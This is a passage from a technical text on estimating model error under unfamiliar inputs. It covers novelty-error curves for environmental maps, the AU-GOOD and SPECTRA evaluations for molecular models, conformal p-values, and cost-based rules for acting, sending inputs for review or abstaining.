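Since the link between novelty and error varies so much, developers have to measure it for their own model. Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to do this for environmental maps, and Schumacher and colleagues applied it to two scores from an earlier section, the dissimilarity index (distance to the nearest training site) and the local point density (the number of similar sites). The procedure is as follows:

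1. Divide the training sites into folds so that the distances from held-out sites to their nearest remaining site resemble the distances from the rest of the map to its nearest site.
2. Predict each held-out site with a model trained on the other folds. Record the error, along with the site's novelty relative to those folds.
3. Sort the sites by novelty, move a window along the list, and compute the root-mean-square error (RMSE) inside it at each position.
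4. Fit a curve through these values that can only rise as novelty rises.
5. Use the curve to look up the expected error at each new location.

The first step keeps the test realistic. If the sites form tight clusters and the folds are random, nearly every held-out site has a close neighbour in the training set. The resulting curve would cover only short distances, even though much of the map may be far from any site.

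The fourth step removes dips that are probably noise by fitting a curve that never falls. Suppose the windows have errors of 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.09. The simplest such fit replaces the middle two with their average, 0.055. Schumacher and colleagues use a smooth curve that also never falls. Both fits hide any real fall in error, so developers should look at the raw window values before relying on the curve.

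The table compares cross-validation estimates with the true errors in the simulation of Europe described earlier. "Inside the area" means inside the area of applicability.

| Training sites | Cross-validation RMSE | RMSE over the whole map | RMSE inside the area | Share of map inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 90.1% |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 96.1% |

With random sites, cross-validation gave a good estimate of the error inside the area but only half the error over the whole map. The error outside follows from the other figures, because squared errors average in proportion to area:

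0.10² = 0.901 × 0.044² + 0.099 × e², so e ≈ 0.29.

The unfamiliar tenth of the map had an error more than six times as large as the rest and accounted for about four-fifths of the total squared error, so a single cutoff captures most of the risk in this case.

The curves also estimate how error varies inside the area. With random sites, the distance-based curve explained 57% of the variation in true error between windows, and the density-based curve explained 74%. With clustered sites, the figures were 40% and 71%. The distance-based curve also underestimated error at the more distant clustered locations, where a warning matters most.

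These results are probably better than most mapmakers can expect. The simulated variable depended closely on the model's climate data, so nearly all the error came from gaps in the training data. When Schumacher and colleagues mapped real plant diversity in South America from 703 sites, the model explained only about half of the variation in cross-validation. In parts of the western Amazon, the distance curve predicted fairly low errors, while the density curve predicted higher ones because few training sites resembled those areas. The true errors are unknown because nobody has measured plant diversity across the whole continent.

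Chemists can fit a similar curve relating expected error to molecular unfamiliarity, the reconstruction score that predicted classifier performance in van Tilborg and colleagues' tests. In either field, the curve ends at the largest novelty seen in cross-validation, and any error estimate beyond that point is a guess.

### Choosing a model for the inputs it will meet

Two models can have different error curves, and the better choice then depends on how familiar the inputs will be in use. Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, turn this idea into a single number, AU-GOOD:

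1. Choose a function that measures the similarity between two molecules, and a series of thresholds.
2. At each threshold, link every pair of molecules that are more similar than the threshold. Put the smallest linked groups into the test set until it holds about a fifth of the data. No test molecule is then more similar to a training molecule than the threshold allows.
3. Train the model on the rest, measure its performance on the test set, and plot performance against the threshold. This is the GOOD curve.
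4. For each molecule in the collection where the model will be used, find its greatest similarity to any training molecule. Count how many fall near each threshold.
5. Average the curve, weighting each point by its share of those molecules.

AU-GOOD = Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ, where Rᵢ is the performance at threshold i and wᵢ is the share of deployment molecules at that level of similarity.

Suppose model A scores 0.8 on similar molecules and 0.5 on dissimilar ones, while model B scores 0.7 and 0.6.

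| Molecules in use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 75% dissimilar | 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.575 | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.625 |
| 75% similar | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725 | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.675 |

B is better for the first collection and A for the second. They tie at 0.65 when the collection is evenly mixed. A team with a new collection only has to recompute the weights, not retrain either model.

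Fernández-Díaz and colleagues found something similar with real data when they compared four models for predicting whether the existing drugs in a library cause mutations. A nearest-neighbour model did poorly on molecules unlike those it was trained on but still came second overall, because most of the drugs resembled the training molecules.

The calculation is approximate. A test set built with a threshold of 0.6 also contains molecules with a similarity of 0.3, so if performance rises with similarity, the curve underestimates performance at 0.6. The derivation also treats performance as an average over individual molecules, which fits accuracy or squared error. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues recommend correlation coefficients instead because they handle unbalanced data better, but a weighted average of correlations isn't the correlation for the whole collection. They acknowledge they have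 not yet checked the estimates against later experiments.

### Checking the similarity function

AU-GOOD makes sense only if performance depends on similarity, so Fernández-Díaz and colleagues test this by computing the Spearman correlation between the threshold and performance. They call this correlation monotonicity. Among the similarity functions that allow the widest range of thresholds, they pick the one with the highest monotonicity.

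The best function differed between datasets. For the mutation data, distances from a chemical language model allowed the widest range of thresholds, but their monotonicity was only 0.24. A fingerprint that records pairs of atoms had a slightly narrower range and a monotonicity of 0.82. For drug half-life, the best choice was a short list of simple properties, such as the number of rings, but its monotonicity was only 0.46.

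Every function failed on a dataset about how well molecules pass through an artificial membrane. The best monotonicity was 0.13, so Fernández-Díaz and colleagues left the dataset out of their comparison of models. It had 1,739 positive examples and only 295 negative ones, and splitting by similarity put about two-thirds of the negatives in the test set. Membrane passage may also depend on small local features that measures of overall structure don't capture.

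The check helps a team that wants to predict error. It cannot show that novelty predicts error in general, because it keeps only the functions for which the link holds. Someone who wants to measure novelty for its own sake, such as a chemist looking for unusual structures, has no reason to prefer the function that best predicts one model's mistakes.

### SPECTRA varies the amount of overlap

An earlier method, SPECTRA, also replaces a single test split with a series of splits. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) applied it to 18 datasets and 19 models in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*. SPECTRA links samples that share a chosen property, such as at least one mutation. It then goes through the samples in random order and deletes each one's linked neighbours with a probability called the spectral parameter. At 0 the result is an ordinary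 random split, and at 1 no test sample shares the property with any training sample. The model's summary score is the area under its curve of performance against this parameter.

| | AU-GOOD | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| What changes along the curve | How similar a test item may be to the training data | What share of test items resemble the training data |
| What stays fixed | No test item exceeds the limit | The definition of "similar" |
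| Weighting | By similarity in the planned use | Equal along the whole curve |
| Check on the similarity function | Monotonicity | None in advance |

SPECTRA's results are strong evidence against relying on one split. A simple model that predicts whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin had an AUROC above 0.9 on a random split, but only 0.5, no better than chance, when the training and test sets had no overlap. The area under its curve of AUROC against overlap was still 0.86, so the drop can't be seen from that number alone. Three neural networks kept an AUROC above 0.7 with no overlap. In a standard protein benchmark, 97% of the test proteins in one official split resembled a training protein, compared with 71% in another, and two models were half as accurate on the second split.

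SPECTRA deletes more samples as the parameter rises, which can leave less training data and may explain part of such a fall. AU-GOOD's splits, by contrast, keep every molecule.

SPECTRA can also reveal a kind of novelty that its designers overlooked. One network's rifampicin results varied widely between splits with the same parameter. Ektefaie and colleagues traced much of this variation to where the mutations fell within a short stretch of one gene. The network did worse when the test mutations covered a different part of that stretch from the training mutations. A protein language model that processes a longer sequence at once did not have this problem.

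Materials scientists also have to choose how to split data into training and test sets. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that rule-of-thumb tests with unseen chemistry or crystal symmetries led to biased conclusions about how well models generalise.

### Conformal p-values stop at a floor

Raw novelty scores have no natural unit, and developers sometimes convert them to conformal p-values. They score n calibration inputs, which are ID inputs kept out of training, and then compute for each new input x

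p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

If 49 of 999 calibration inputs score higher than a new input, its p-value is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.05. If new ID inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, at most 5% of them will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. This holds for any score, however badly scaled, so p-values are a good way to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate.

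Conformal p-values are a poor way to measure how far away an input is. Suppose the highest score among 999 calibration inputs is 8.2. An input that scores 8.3 and one that scores 8,300 both get the minimum p-value, 1/1,000 = 0.001. A leopard and an orange could therefore tie under a CIFAR-10 classifier even if the raw score correctly ranked the orange as less familiar. Using 9,999 calibration inputs would lower the minimum to 0.0001, but all inputs scoring above the new highest calibration score would still tie. Developers who need to know how unfamiliar these inputs are should keep the raw scores.

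A p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that the input has a 0.1% chance of being ID, or that the model has a 99.9% chance of being wrong. The chance that the input is ID depends on how common OOD inputs are, and estimating the chance that the model is wrong requires a fitted error curve.

### Act, review or stop

A system that has an estimate of its error probability, p, can choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer causes a loss of 10, so the expected loss from acting is 10p. Sending the input to a person adds a loss of 1 for their time, and the person misses a fifth of the errors, so the expected loss from review is 1 + 2p. Stopping always causes a loss of 2.

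| Error probability | Act (10p) | Review (1 + 2p) | Stop (2) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | Act |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | Review |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2.2 | 2 | Stop |

Acting and reviewing have the same expected loss when 10p = 1 + 2p, which gives p = 0.125. Reviewing and stopping have the same expected loss when 1 + 2p = 2, which gives p = 0.5. The system should therefore act when the probability of error is below 12.5%, review when it is between 12.5% and 50%, and stop when it is higher. If the fitted curve reaches those two probabilities at novelty scores of 0.3 and 0.9, those scores are the thresholds.

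The shape of the curve relating novelty to error probability matters as much as the losses assigned to each outcome. If the error probability levels off at 40%, as it might for a model whose predictions drift towards a reasonable default, stopping never has the lowest expected loss, however novel the input. If the error probability is 5% at low novelty, 30% at medium novelty and 10% at high novelty, the responses with the lowest expected loss are to act, review and act again. A rule with two novelty thresholds can't produce that sequence if it moves from acting to reviewing to stopping as novelty rises.

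An inaccurate curve can lead the system to choose a worse response. Suppose the curve estimates a 10% probability of error when the true probability is 30%. The system acts, with an expected loss of 3, when review would have had a loss of 1.6. The risk is greatest for very novel inputs, because the curve is based on the least data there.

A single threshold does just as well if only two responses are worthwhile. Without review, the system in the example should act below p = 0.2 and stop above it. Review helps most at p = 0.2, where acting and stopping each cost 2. If the fixed cost of a review were more than 1.6 instead of 1, review would cost more than 2 even there, and the system could drop it. A single threshold is also enough if no input's error probability reaches 50%, because the system then chooses only between acting and reviewing.

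With the original costs and equal numbers of inputs at the three probabilities in the table, the average cost is 1.30 with all three responses, 1.37 without stopping and 1.50 without review. Most of the benefit in this example comes from adding review. The normalised semantic risk from an earlier section uses similar costs to evaluate a three-way detector rather than to choose a response.

### Systems that respond by degree

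Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested a system that grows more cautious as inputs become less familiar, without a separate novelty score. Its reward is 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action rather than the class. With ten classes, a blind guess earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the optimal constant solution leads to abstaining.

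The reward-predicting system abstained more often as photographs of cars became noisier. It also abstained more under natural shifts on three other datasets, such as clip art shown to a network trained on product photographs. An ordinary classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system outperformed the classifier by more as the shift grew.

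The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because it had no rule for abstaining. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if p − 4(1 − p) > 0, where p is now the probability of being *right*, so a sensible rule would be to answer only above 80% confidence. In their best-case comparison, Kang and colleagues applied a rule of this kind after adjusting the classifier's confidence using the unfamiliar images themselves. This version earned somewhat more reward than the reward-predicting system. A fairer test would apply the 80% rule without that adjustment.

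The choice of rewards can produce the same caution in a language model. In the 2024 experiments, a correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one scored −3. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if "I don't know" also scored −3, and said "I don't know" more often if that reply scored 0. A random guess among four options has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

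In a longer answer, a model can leave out the details it is unsure of, rather than answering in full or abstaining. A separate reward model usually grades such answers during training, and it can also be wrong about unfamiliar topics. Kang and colleagues found that grades that were too high did more harm than grades that were too low. Training with a reward model designed to avoid overestimates produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than training with a standard one.

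Mapmakers have a more explicit set of graded responses. CAST, a free R package, computes the dissimilarity index, the local point density and the area of applicability. Schumacher and colleagues recommend using these measures to leave regions outside the area of applicability blank, publish the expected error alongside predictions elsewhere, and send field teams to places with few similar training sites. Their simulation tested how well the scores predict error, but not whether these responses lead to better decisions.
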